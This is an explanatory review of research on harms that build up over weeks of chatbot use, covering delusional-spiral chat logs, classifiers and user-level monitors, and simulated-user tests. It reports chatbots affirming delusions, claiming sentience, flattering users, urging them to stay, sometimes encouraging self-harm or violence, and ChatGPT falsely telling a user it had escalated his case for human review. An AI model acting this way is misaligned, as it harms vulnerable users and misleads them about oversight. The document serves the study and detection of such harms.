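# Detecting harms from AI chatbots that build up over weeks of use

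## What it means for harm to build up over weeks

Cumulative harm is harm that grows with repeated use of a chatbot, or appears only after it, and may not show in any single conversation. People use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for work, information and personal advice, and companion chatbots for friendship or romance. Many return to the same chatbot for months. Safety testing has mostly looked at single replies or conversations, which is a reasonable way to catch dangerous instructions or encouragement to self-harm but works less well for cumulative harm. Researchers look for cumulative harm in chat logs, simulated conversations, experiments lasting weeks, repeated surveys and companies' usage records.

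Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, give a hypothetical case in which a user mentions depressive thoughts to a chatbot ten times. If all ten mentions fall within one conversation, the user may just be curious about the subject, but if they are spread over ten weekly conversations, they may point to a lasting and more dangerous pattern. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, and a program that processes each conversation separately has no record of the time between mentions.

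A session is one uninterrupted conversation between a user and a chatbot. A trajectory is the ordered course of one user's sessions, and of that user's state, over weeks or months. The definition includes the user's state because the chat history is only part of what happened. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that the user's interpretation of the replies, advice from other people and events elsewhere in life all affect what follows. Counting bad replies is a poor measure of a trajectory because order matters too. A request for private information may be more persuasive once the user trusts the chatbot, and a later reply may undo the damage of an earlier one.

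Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs, marked by distress at losing it or difficulty doing without it. Frequent or enjoyable use does not qualify by itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from psychology between liking an activity and wanting to continue it. The two normally go together, but dependence can develop when a person keeps wanting something that gives less and less pleasure. Kirk and colleagues tracked one sign of this, which they call separation distress, by asking users each week how sad they felt when conversations ended.

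Belief drift is a gradual change in a user's beliefs or attitudes over repeated conversations. Li and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each time, the assistant acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation, without breaking any rule. But over many sessions it keeps validating the same account, and the person finds it harder to consider other explanations. The example involves sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm a user's views whether or not those views merit it.

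Belief drift can also be good for the user. People often ask for advice because they want to change their minds, and a chatbot might help someone become more confident or less lonely. Measuring a change in the user is not enough to show harm, so Li and colleagues argue that an assessment must specify a bad outcome and then examine how AI use relates to it.

Mitchell and colleagues sort long-term effects into four classes:

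- **Socio-affective** effects concern feelings and relationships. A user comes to rely on the chatbot emotionally, and relationships with other people suffer.
- **Cognitive** effects concern skills. Someone who hands reasoning over to a chatbot gets out of practice, and the loss is invisible in any one session.
- **Epistemic** effects concern beliefs, goals and values. A chatbot might spread persuasion so thinly across sessions that a detector working on one session misses it.
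- **Clinical** effects concern mental health. Use becomes compulsive, and its rate climbs over time.

The classes group harms by the kind of change involved, not by severity. Delusional spirals, in which a chatbot's affirmation entrenches a user's delusions, are classed as epistemic even though they can end in a psychiatric emergency. The evidence is also more direct for some harms than for others. For the loss of skills, Mitchell and colleagues draw partly on research into satellite navigation, which supports the general mechanism but is little help in estimating how fast chatbot use would erode skills.

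### Why a transcript may not show the harm

Sometimes the signs of harm are in the text but are scattered across many transcripts. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe "repeated small nudges" in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, which together influence a user's beliefs and habits while the model still passes common tests. Part of the difficulty is that a single sign is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that users whose mood is worsening mention hopelessness in half of their sessions, and other users in one session out of ten. Over ten sessions, a rule that flags a user at the first mention would flag nearly all the worsening users but also 65% of the others. A rule that requires mentions in at least four of the ten sessions would flag 83% of the worsening users and only 1.3% of the others.

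Applying the four-session rule requires linking a user's sessions. A user-level monitor does this by combining signals from one user's separate conversations before assessing risk. A per-conversation classifier is a program that labels a message or conversation as risky without using the user's other conversations, so it cannot apply the rule.

Both kinds of system produce false positives, which are alarms about people who are fine, and false negatives, which are failures to flag people who are not. In the invented example, the four-session rule misses 17% of the worsening users. Its false positive rate is only 1.3%, but it applies to a much larger group. If one user in a hundred is worsening, then among 100,000 users the rule would correctly flag about 830 people and wrongly flag about 1,270, so most of its alarms would be false. The rule would probably do worse on real sessions, because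 the calculation treats each session as an independent draw. Some people write gloomily for years without getting worse, and they would set off the alarm repeatedly.

Other harm does not appear in the conversations. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), French adults who were asked to hold a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days ate more dinners alone than a comparison group did. The researchers learned this from a survey question, as they had planned in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Someone reading a friendly chat about the day would have no reason to suspect it. Anderson and colleagues make the same point about regret, progress towards goals and the health of relationships, all of which can change days or weeks after a conversation ends. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that a user who never mentions a symptom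 may still have it.

Analyzing one user's transcripts together helps when the signs of harm are weak and spread across conversations, but it gives up some of that user's privacy. It helps much less when the user never writes about the harm. Detecting that kind of harm usually requires asking the user or measuring something in the user's life.

### Three time courses

Harm connected with repeated use can develop in different ways, and the time course determines how long a study must last to find it.

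An effect may appear at once and persist. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Some discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot and others with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. Participants generally preferred advice from friends and family to the AI's, but less strongly if they used the sycophantic chatbot. This difference emerged early and lasted all three weeks.

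An effect may instead grow with exposure. In the same trial, participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic version. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot could not have accumulated information about them. The increase most likely came from a change in the users themselves. Kirk and colleagues found that separation distress rose by an average of about 1.9 percentage points a week over four weeks. But the rise came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so some of it may have been a reaction to the coming loss rather than a slow accumulation.

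Finally, an effect may appear only after a delay. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one group of ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks and another group for one day. When the two weeks ended, the groups did not differ significantly in feelings of competence or autonomy. Two weeks later, after people had been free to use AI again, the group with the longer break scored higher on both.

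This is suggestive evidence for a delay, but I would not call it firm if the question is how chatbot use does harm.

Stopping may not simply reverse the effects of starting. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey. Also, a difference that is statistically significant on one date but not on another may have changed little in size.

Only growing and delayed effects strictly require long observation to discover. A one-day study could detect an immediate effect, and longer observation would show whether it persists. Some effects fade. Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots they had adjusted to seek a relationship with the user with chatbots they had adjusted to avoid one. In the first session, users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 percentage points more engaging. By the twentieth session, the advantage was 4 points, so a one-session test would have greatly overstated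 their lasting appeal.

A long study must measure participants repeatedly to show that harm builds up, because a single measurement at the end of a month could give the same result for an immediate, a growing or a delayed effect. Repeated exposure may also produce no visible growth in the effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, surveyed participants weekly while a chatbot covertly argued against their opinions, and found no clear evidence that the effect increased over time.

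### Separating the chatbot's effect from everything else

Suppose a user becomes more isolated over three months of heavy chatbot use. The chatbot may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. *A guide to improve your causal inferences from observational data* sets out three conditions for calling one thing a cause of another: the two must vary together, the cause must come first, and no third factor may account for the link. Chat logs can sometimes help establish the order of events, but they rarely rule out a third factor, such as a divorce or a lost job.

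Random assignment deals with this problem by letting chance decide who receives which treatment. In a large enough trial, divorces and lost jobs will then be about equally common in every group. Outcomes in the control group provide an estimate of what would have happened without the treatment. What the trial measures also depends on the choice of control group. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones, which isolates the effect of affirmation. A comparison with people who received no chatbot would measure the broader effect of using one at all.

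Trials often report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people ordinarily differ. This makes results from different questionnaires comparable, but it can also make them hard to picture. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted them by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points. These are averages, so a shift of 0.05 points could mean that everyone moved very slightly, or that one person in fifty moved by 2.5 points and nobody else moved. Those results have very different implications for safety, and Li and colleagues warn that an average can conceal a harmed subgroup.

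Comparing people with each other can also give a different answer from comparing one person with their own past. *Age Trajectories of Perceptual Speed and Loneliness* gives the example of two people, one lonely with poor cognitive functioning and the other neither lonely nor impaired. The difference between them does not imply that either person's thinking will get worse during a lonely period. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* found a greater risk of losing interest in things, a symptom of depression, among people who used fewer apps than was usual for them, but not among people who habitually used fewer apps than others.

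A user who has always written gloomily may look alarming every week compared with other users, but would show no change compared with their own earlier messages. A personal baseline could therefore prevent some false positives. However, it has to come from before the harm began, and a change from it may still have nothing to do with the chatbot.

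## Chat logs of harmed users, and what message-by-message classifiers see in them

Chat logs record what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other before and during a harmful episode, so they may show how the harm developed. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered in ChatGPT.

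Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them, and journalists referred a few more. All 19 users showed evidence of delusions because the researchers dropped logs without it. Nine users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine discussed the sentience of the AI at length. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

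### How the researchers coded the messages

The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to annotate by hand. The team read samples and drafted 53 codes, each describing something a message might contain, then cut the list to 28 over several rounds of trial annotation. One code, for example, covers chatbot messages that claim or imply sentience, and another covers users' expressions of suicidal thoughts. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message with the three before it and scored how well the message matched a code, from 0 to 10. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence and a few others.

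To check the model, the researchers took ten messages it had flagged for each code and ten chosen at random, 560 in all, and had three people judge each one. The model's labels matched the human majority on 77.9% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.566. A similar statistic for agreement among the human raters was 0.613, so people also often disagreed about what these messages meant.

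The randomly chosen half of the sample is the better guide to the study's headline rates, because the other half contains only messages the model had already flagged. Among the 280 random messages, human majorities found the code in question 25 times, while the model flagged it 49 times, catching 19 of those 25 and adding 30 false positives. If the whole corpus is similar, the published rates are on average about twice what human readers would have reported, though accuracy varied widely between codes. Humans agreed with 13 of the model's 14 flags for claims of sentience, but with only 4 of its 13 flags for attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

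The main rates below are averages across participants. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots endorsed delusions in 29.4% of theirs. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of messages and offered affirmation or encouragement in 65%. The 37.5% rate for grand significance is probably much too high.

The team checked messages about suicide and violence more carefully. Two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent ones. Their review removed false positives but could not recover messages that the model had missed. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%.

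The alarming one-in-three figure is based on very few people, since only two of the 19 users wrote five or more violent messages. The researchers also did not hand-check every chatbot reply as they had the user messages, and in the validation sample humans agreed with only 3 of the 10 messages that the model flagged as facilitating violence. The model's flags are probably more accurate directly after a violent message, where facilitation is more common. Even so, the figure describes a handful of conversations and is a poor estimate of how chatbots in general respond.

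The study's larger limitation is its lack of a comparison group. A chatbot that affirms a deluded user in 65% of its messages may affirm someone planning a garden just as often, and we can't tell without ordinary users' logs. The study also can't estimate prevalence, because everyone in it reported harm. The participants selected themselves, too. People who still believe they have discovered a new physics are unlikely to answer a survey about harm from chatbots, so the sample probably overrepresents people who came to doubt their beliefs or whose families stepped in. Finally, the logs alone are not enough to establish that the chatbot caused the delusions.

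### Turns within a conversation and weeks of use

Moore and colleagues statistically analyzed change in the logs only within single conversations. For each message, they counted how many messages remained in the conversation, then compared messages with and without a given code at the same relative position. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after one without it.

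The result means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. At a fixed relative position, the remaining length depends only on the total length. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, 500 are left, compared with 50 in a conversation of 100. Romance may prolong conversations, or long conversations may give romance time to develop.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same set of messages to study how users and chatbots influence each other. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will also be delusional, and this influence fades by a constant proportion every turn. The user's influence on the chatbot started at 5.68 on the model's log-odds scale and had a half-life of 0.46 turns. The chatbot's influence on the user started lower, at 1.25, but had a half-life of 0.81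 turns, so it was the stronger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted longest, with a half-life of about 2.5 turns.

The model fitted the data far better when it included influence in both directions than when it assumed the chatbot had no effect on the user. This is consistent with the user and chatbot feeding each other's delusions, but it doesn't prove it, because something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could also make delusional messages from both sides cluster together.

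The model measures time in turns rather than days, so it can't represent what happens to a belief between a conversation on Monday and the next one on Thursday. A message's influence halves every 2.5 turns, which leaves less than 1% after 20 turns. New delusional messages can keep renewing that influence, which is how a long conversation stays delusional.

Conversation length affects newer models too. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed excerpts from 18 of these users' logs to a range of chatbots. The chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after 30.0% of suicidal messages, and after 41.1% when the excerpt followed 350 earlier messages, which a user could exchange in a weekend.

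Eleven of the 19 original logs have timestamps, and these logs span 346 to 1,006 days. Five of the others consist of a single conversation. Most of the evidence of change across sessions is in the researchers' summaries of what happened to each person. One user started by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another had the chatbot write a message meant to preserve its personality, and pasted it into one new conversation after another.

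In 12 of the 14 logs with more than one conversation, the longest conversation came in the first half of the user's history, which is weak evidence that these trajectories did not depend on conversations getting steadily longer. Moore and colleagues did not track how their codes changed from week to week, although the timestamps for 11 users would allow it.

### From text to score to threshold

A per-conversation classifier turns text into numbers, turns the numbers into a score, and compares the score with a threshold. The simplest detector in a study by Microsoft researchers, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, is a good illustration. An embedding model first converts a chatbot's reply into a list of 3,072 numbers, in such a way that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and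 converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. During training, an algorithm adjusts w and b so that labelled examples of the behavior tend to score higher than other replies. The classifier then flags any reply whose score reaches the threshold.

The best threshold depends on which errors matter more. Precision is the share of flagged replies that show the behavior, and recall is the share of replies showing the behavior that the classifier flags. A lower threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. The F1 score, a common summary of the two, is their harmonic mean and is high only when both are high.

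A language model can also do the scoring, as Gemini did for the delusion logs. This tends to handle subtle wording better but costs much more per message. So Akpinar and colleagues tried a cascade, in which the cheaper classifier screens every reply with a low threshold, a language model judges only the replies that pass, and a reply is flagged when both agree.

Classifiers differ in how much of the conversation they process. The detector above scores a single reply, and the Gemini annotator had three earlier messages for context. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) used a language model to reassess the entire conversation at every turn. This accounts for slow change within a conversation, but nothing carries over when the user opens a new one.

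### Did anyone miss the signs in Allan Brooks's case?

In May 2025, ChatGPT user Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in a delusional spiral. ChatGPT told him that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later got Brooks's permission to analyze the transcript, which is over a million words long. He wrote in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

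Adler retroactively ran classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published that March to study emotional well-being. In a sample of 200 messages, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks, according to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. A second report, *ChatGPT Delusions*, adds that more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

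So classifiers that existed before the episode could detect the behavior in individual messages, without using the rest of the month's conversation. OpenAI had called the classifiers a first step and had not committed to using them in practice. Adler's results do not establish whether the company was running anything similar on Brooks's account in May, so they do not show that anyone there ignored a warning.

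They also do not show that the classifiers could have reliably warned of harm. Most agreement is harmless, and a chatbot will often agree with someone who asks for help with a sound plan. Before setting a threshold, OpenAI would need to know how often the same classifiers flag messages in the chats of users who are fine. If the rate was 85% for Brooks and 10% for a typical user, a simple count would have separated the two within a day, but a typical rate of 70% would have made this much harder.

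OpenAI's failure to act was clearer when Brooks reported the episode himself. He told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to hear about it, and ChatGPT replied that it had escalated the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described a severe psychological impact, and offered the transcripts. After an automated exchange, support explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he protested, they sent general advice about chatbots making mistakes, and a third attempt was no more successful. Fortune (2025) quotes Adler as saying that the "human safety nets" seemed not to have worked.

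No classifier was needed at that point, because a user had reported the harm in plain words and offered the evidence. The case is therefore good evidence of a failure to respond. It is weaker evidence about detection, because it suggests that usable signals existed but doesn't show how well a system built on them would have performed across millions of accounts.

### Flags that come in clusters

Akpinar and colleagues come closer to an answer because they ran the same detectors on harmed users' conversations and on more ordinary ones. They chose eight behaviors that a detector can find in a single chatbot reply. Four are claims to have a human trait, namely consciousness, life experience, a body or emotions. The other four are asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake, presenting the chatbot as better than human relationships, promising to agree no matter what, and helping the user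 violate another person's privacy. The researchers call these behaviors risk factors rather than harms, since an affectionate reply may be fine for one user and bad for another. Their detectors flag only the chatbot's behavior, partly to limit the use of users' messages.

The researchers trained the detectors on 47,062 artificial replies generated and labelled by language models. One human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4%. The table gives each detector's precision and recall on human-labelled replies held back from training, and the share of replies it flagged in two collections of real conversations. WildChat contains conversations that people let researchers record in return for access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The *DelusionEval* collection contains excerpts from the logs of harmed users.

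| Detector | Precision | Recall | Flagged in *DelusionEval* | Flagged in WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 0.76 | 0.74 | 37.8% | 3.2% |
| Small neural network | 0.80 | 0.71 | 32.7% | 3.8% |
| Language model alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 21.5% | 0.4% |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 14.9% | 1.5% |

All four detectors flagged far more replies from the harmed users' conversations, and the cascade's rate was about ten times as high. Part of this gap arises because *DelusionEval* looked for passages that showed delusion-linked behavior. When it reran GPT-4o on the same passages, 50.3% of the replies contained delusional content, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. A random sample of the same users' conversations would presumably produce fewer flags.

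The WildChat column also looks odd. The cascade flags a reply only if the language model also flags it, so it should not flag more replies than the language model does alone, but it flagged nearly four times as many. This makes the cascade's 1.5% and the tenfold ratio hard to interpret.

The study then looked at how flags were arranged in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 *DelusionEval* conversations. If a reply showed one of the behaviors, the next reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely to show it as an average reply was. The lowest figure was for claiming emotions and the highest for asking the user to stay. Different behaviors also tended to turn up in the same reply, between 3.6 and 15.3 times as often as they would by chance. (Encouraging privacy violations was too rare to measure.)

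The clustering that Akpinar and colleagues found could come from escalation, from stable differences between conversations, or from both, so these ratios do not show that one such reply leads to the next. Suppose that in a tenth of conversations, the chatbot has an independent 50% chance of claiming to have emotions in each reply, and that it never does in the rest. Overall, 5% of replies contain the claim. After a reply that contains it, the chance that the next one does is 50%, ten times the average, even though nothing is building up in any conversation.

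Either way, a monitor can use the number of flags in a conversation. But the conversations average fewer than nine chatbot replies, so "persistence" here means persistence over minutes. The researchers had no measure of how the users were doing, and they say linking patterns of flags to harm will need separate long-term studies.

### Detecting overreliance in what users write

Emotional dependence is a condition of the user, so a detector that examines only chatbot replies will have trouble finding it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed the user's side of conversations, using transcripts that users of the companion services Replika and Character.AI had donated to an earlier study. After removing purely fictional role-play, they had 114 transcripts from 110 adults.

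Their taxonomy separates emotional overreliance from relational harm. Emotional overreliance, a concept close to emotional dependence, concerns how a person relies on the chatbot and is divided into 14 behaviors that can appear in a user's message. Relational harm concerns what happens to the person as a result and has 35 categories, from sadness to divorce. A user who was already sad for other reasons and mentioned it to the chatbot does not count as harmed.

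Between three and five people labelled each transcript independently, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority supported. Agreement was fairly good, with a median Krippendorff's alpha (another statistic that corrects for chance) of 0.73 for the overreliance codes. At least one overreliance behavior appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 60.7% of the messages with overreliance. Harm appeared in 12 transcripts.

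The two most common behaviors were sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which together made up 62% of all instances. Many contented users do both, and Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behavior establishes a problem, so the first figure does not measure the share of users who rely too much on their companions. The behaviors that most strongly suggest a problem were much rarer. Five users said they no longer needed to talk to other people, and one described returning to the chatbot compulsively.

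The researchers then tested whether three openly available language models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could reproduce the human labels. For 12 of the 14 behaviors, at least one combination of model and prompt met their standard, which included an F1 score of at least 0.70. The best score was 0.93 for deferring to the chatbot on emotional questions and 0.70 for treating it as a genuine companion. These are the best results from many combinations tested on the same data, so scores on new transcripts would probably be lower. The models also received up to five messages that came after the one they were labeling, which a live monitor would not have.

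The mix of messages in the test also makes the detectors look more accurate than they would be in practice. Nguyen and colleagues used four messages without the behavior for every one with it, but most of the behaviors are far rarer than that in real use. On the test mix, an imaginary detector that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 2.5% of other messages would be correct in 90% of its flags. About 1.6% of users' messages showed the kind of trust in the chatbot that the taxonomy calls parasocial, and at that rate only 37% of the detector's flags would be correct. The real drop might be smaller, because the researchers deliberately filled half of the negative examples with other overreliance behaviors, which are easier to mistake for the one being detected.

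No model detected either of the two remaining behaviors, compulsive return and no longer needing other people. Good results were unlikely with only one example of the first and five of the second. A more basic problem is that compulsive return happens between conversations. A user who opens the app forty times a day may never mention it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such behavior requires evidence across sessions, and their data contain little. Among the 63 people whose transcripts had usable timestamps, the median history covered 0.1 days, or a little over two hours. A few very long histories raised the average to 92 days.

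### Two users with the same scores

Suppose a classifier rates conversations without error from 1 (no sign of trouble) to 10 (severe). Two users each have one conversation a week for ten weeks.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Falling user | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

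Both users have an average score of 5.5 and a maximum of 10. With a threshold of 7, the classifier flags four conversations for each, so the earlier rule of four sessions out of ten would flag both. The two users have the same ten scores in a different order, so any rule that ignores order will give the same result for both.

Judging each conversation as it happens does not solve the problem either. In week 5 the rising user, who is getting worse, scores 5 and the falling user, who is recovering, scores 6, so the classifier rates the recovering user as slightly more worrying. It does not flag the rising user until week 7.

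A rule that takes the order of the weeks into account can easily tell the two users apart. Subtracting the average of the first three weeks from the average of the last three gives +7 for the rising user and −7 for the falling one, and the opposite trends are already clear by week 5. A user-level monitor could apply a rule like this.

Real scores would be much messier. Gemini and the human majority disagreed on about a fifth of the validation messages in the delusion logs, so a rise of a point or two over a few weeks may mean nothing. A falling score may mean that the user is recovering, or just that they have stopped confiding in the chatbot.

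## Tests run before release: single replies and simulated users

Chat logs only exist once people have used a chatbot, so a developer who wants to find problems before release has to create the conversations. The simplest way is to send the model one message and judge its reply against a written rule. This doesn't test repeated use, but it could still be useful if models that behave badly in a single reply also tend to behave badly over weeks of use.

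### What a single reply can predict

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, built a large test of single replies from WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They wrote nine rules for a chatbot's social behavior, including that it should not claim to have emotions, flatter the user, present itself as a replacement for human relationships or use hooks to prolong the conversation. They then searched 1.4 million English conversations for opening messages where ChatGPT's reply broke a rule. A small language model kept only casual chat and flagged likely violations, which two stronger models then checked. After the researchers dropped near-duplicates and mislabelled messages, 322 remained. Language models produced 647 more by rewriting real messages that had nearly qualified, keeping their topic and tone.

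Three older models then answered all 969 messages, and whenever one broke a rule, the researchers recorded that rule as a check for that message, for a total of 3,147 checks. A new model gets one attempt at each message, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges its reply against that message's checks. Of the 26 models tested, Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, 13.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 19.2%. The worst, Grok 3, failed about 68% of the checks. Rates in ordinary use would presumably be much lower, because the researchers chose messages that had already caused problems for at least one model.

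Huang and colleagues also reworded 18 of the messages without changing the meaning, and 71 of 324 verdicts flipped. Verdicts under the rule against hooks were the least stable, with 14 of 36 flipping. The judges disagreed about this rule too, with GPT-5.4 flagging 79.3% of replies and Claude Opus 4.6 flagging only 49.3%. All three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the test is better at ranking models than at measuring how often each one breaks the rules. It measures hooks poorly, even though they are the behavior on the list most directly connected with repeated use.

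To see whether an opening reply predicts later ones, the researchers took 90 of the messages, had three models answer each, and continued the 270 conversations for three more exchanges, with another language model writing the user's side. The chatbot broke a rule in the later exchanges in 82.4% of cases where its opening reply had broken the same rule, compared with 45.9% where it had not. A later violation was 1.79 times as likely after an opening violation.

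Short tests give some information about longer conversations, but they miss a lot. Nearly half of the conversations that began without a violation had one a few messages later.

Like the clusters of flags in the *DelusionEval* conversations, this ratio does not show that one bad reply causes the next. Among cases that opened with a violation, the violation rate stayed close to 68% at each later turn, which looks more like a stable tendency than escalation. Among the other cases, it rose from 25.6% to 31.5%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 43.5 points to 36 in two turns, so the opening reply may be a much weaker predictor of the fiftieth message than of the second.

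Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real WildChat conversations of two to five turns. Models that did well on opening messages mostly did well here too (the rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order), but there were large exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 30.8% of checks on opening messages and 64.7% in the longer conversations, while GPT-4o went from 39.9% to 37.5%. Longer conversations give both models more chances to break a rule, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. A developer who compared the two on opening replies alone would have picked Claude, which did much worse in the longer conversations.

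The main limitation of this design is that all the earlier chatbot replies in the real conversations are ChatGPT's, so the test measures how a model handles an existing situation, not how its own replies would have led there. Adding more messages would not fix this. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that their tests cannot capture notifications, time limits or long-term patterns of use. They treat violations as precursors of harm, without claiming that a single violation harms anyone, and say that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time.

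### How a simulated-user test works

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person in a test conversation. It lets researchers run thousands of long conversations without exposing vulnerable people to a chatbot that might hurt them.

The researcher starts with a persona, which may describe someone's background, beliefs and troubles, or may just be samples of a real person's writing. The researcher then plans how the conversation will escalate. *The Psychogenic Machine*, an early test for delusions published in 2025, uses 16 cases, each with a script of 12 turns in four phases. A script makes comparisons fair because every chatbot faces the same escalation, but the imaginary person gets worse even if the chatbot gives excellent advice. A simulated user that can react freely is more realistic, but the researcher has less control because each chatbot is in a different conversation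 after a few turns.

The chatbot and the simulated user then take turns, and a classifier or another language model scores every turn. Finally, the researcher fits a straight line to the scores:

score at turn t = a + b·t

Here a is the starting level and b is the slope, the average change per turn. If a score for delusional language rises steadily from 0.30 at turn 1 to 0.60 at turn 16, the slope is 0.02. Researchers compare slopes rather than average scores between chatbots or kinds of user, because a persona with strange beliefs will have a high average score whatever the chatbot does.

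Some tests actively search for failures. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) kept revising their simulated therapy clients until the chatbot failed. This is a good way to find worst cases, but it doesn't show how common they are.

A rising line can mean that the chatbot is changing or that the simulated user is. If the chatbot becomes more agreeable as the conversation gets longer, the test has measured a real property of the model, because the replies come from the system that people will use. If the simulated user becomes more deluded, the test shows only that a language model wrote text like that of a person who is getting worse, and a real person might have reacted differently.

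### Chatbots facing a user who gets worse on schedule

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users in *Lost in Delusion*. They collected 40 public reports of delusions that chatbots had reinforced, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 personas that recombined features of the cases. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, played each persona in 16-turn conversations. Each persona had two versions, one with distress and a delusion and one with the same distress alone, so comparing their results gives an estimate of what the delusion adds.

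A language model judged whether each reply confirmed a delusion, enabled harm or directed the user to sources of help. It agreed well with human annotators on these three questions, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.72 and 0.82.

When the user had a delusion, fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it, compared with 41% from Llama 3.3 70B and between 53% and 61% from three smaller open-weight models. In the final, most dangerous phase, one of the smaller models, OLMo 3 7B, referred users to help in 37.2% of its replies if they were only distressed, but in 8.3% if they also had a delusion.

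The models often detected the user's distress but failed to act on it. When the researchers had them rate the distress before replying, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of turns in the final phase, with or without a delusion.

Aquilina and colleagues also varied how quickly the user got worse. The table gives the number of turns in each phase.

| Schedule | No distress | Mild | Moderate | Moderate, with thoughts of harm |
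|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Long moderate phase | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Long mild phase | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The choice of schedule had a negligible effect on the average outcome. But each schedule, which the researchers call a distress trajectory, fits inside a single conversation, and all three end with the same four turns. Starting the distress a few messages earlier or later is a poor simulation of a crisis that develops over weeks, so the result is weak evidence that pace doesn't matter in real use.

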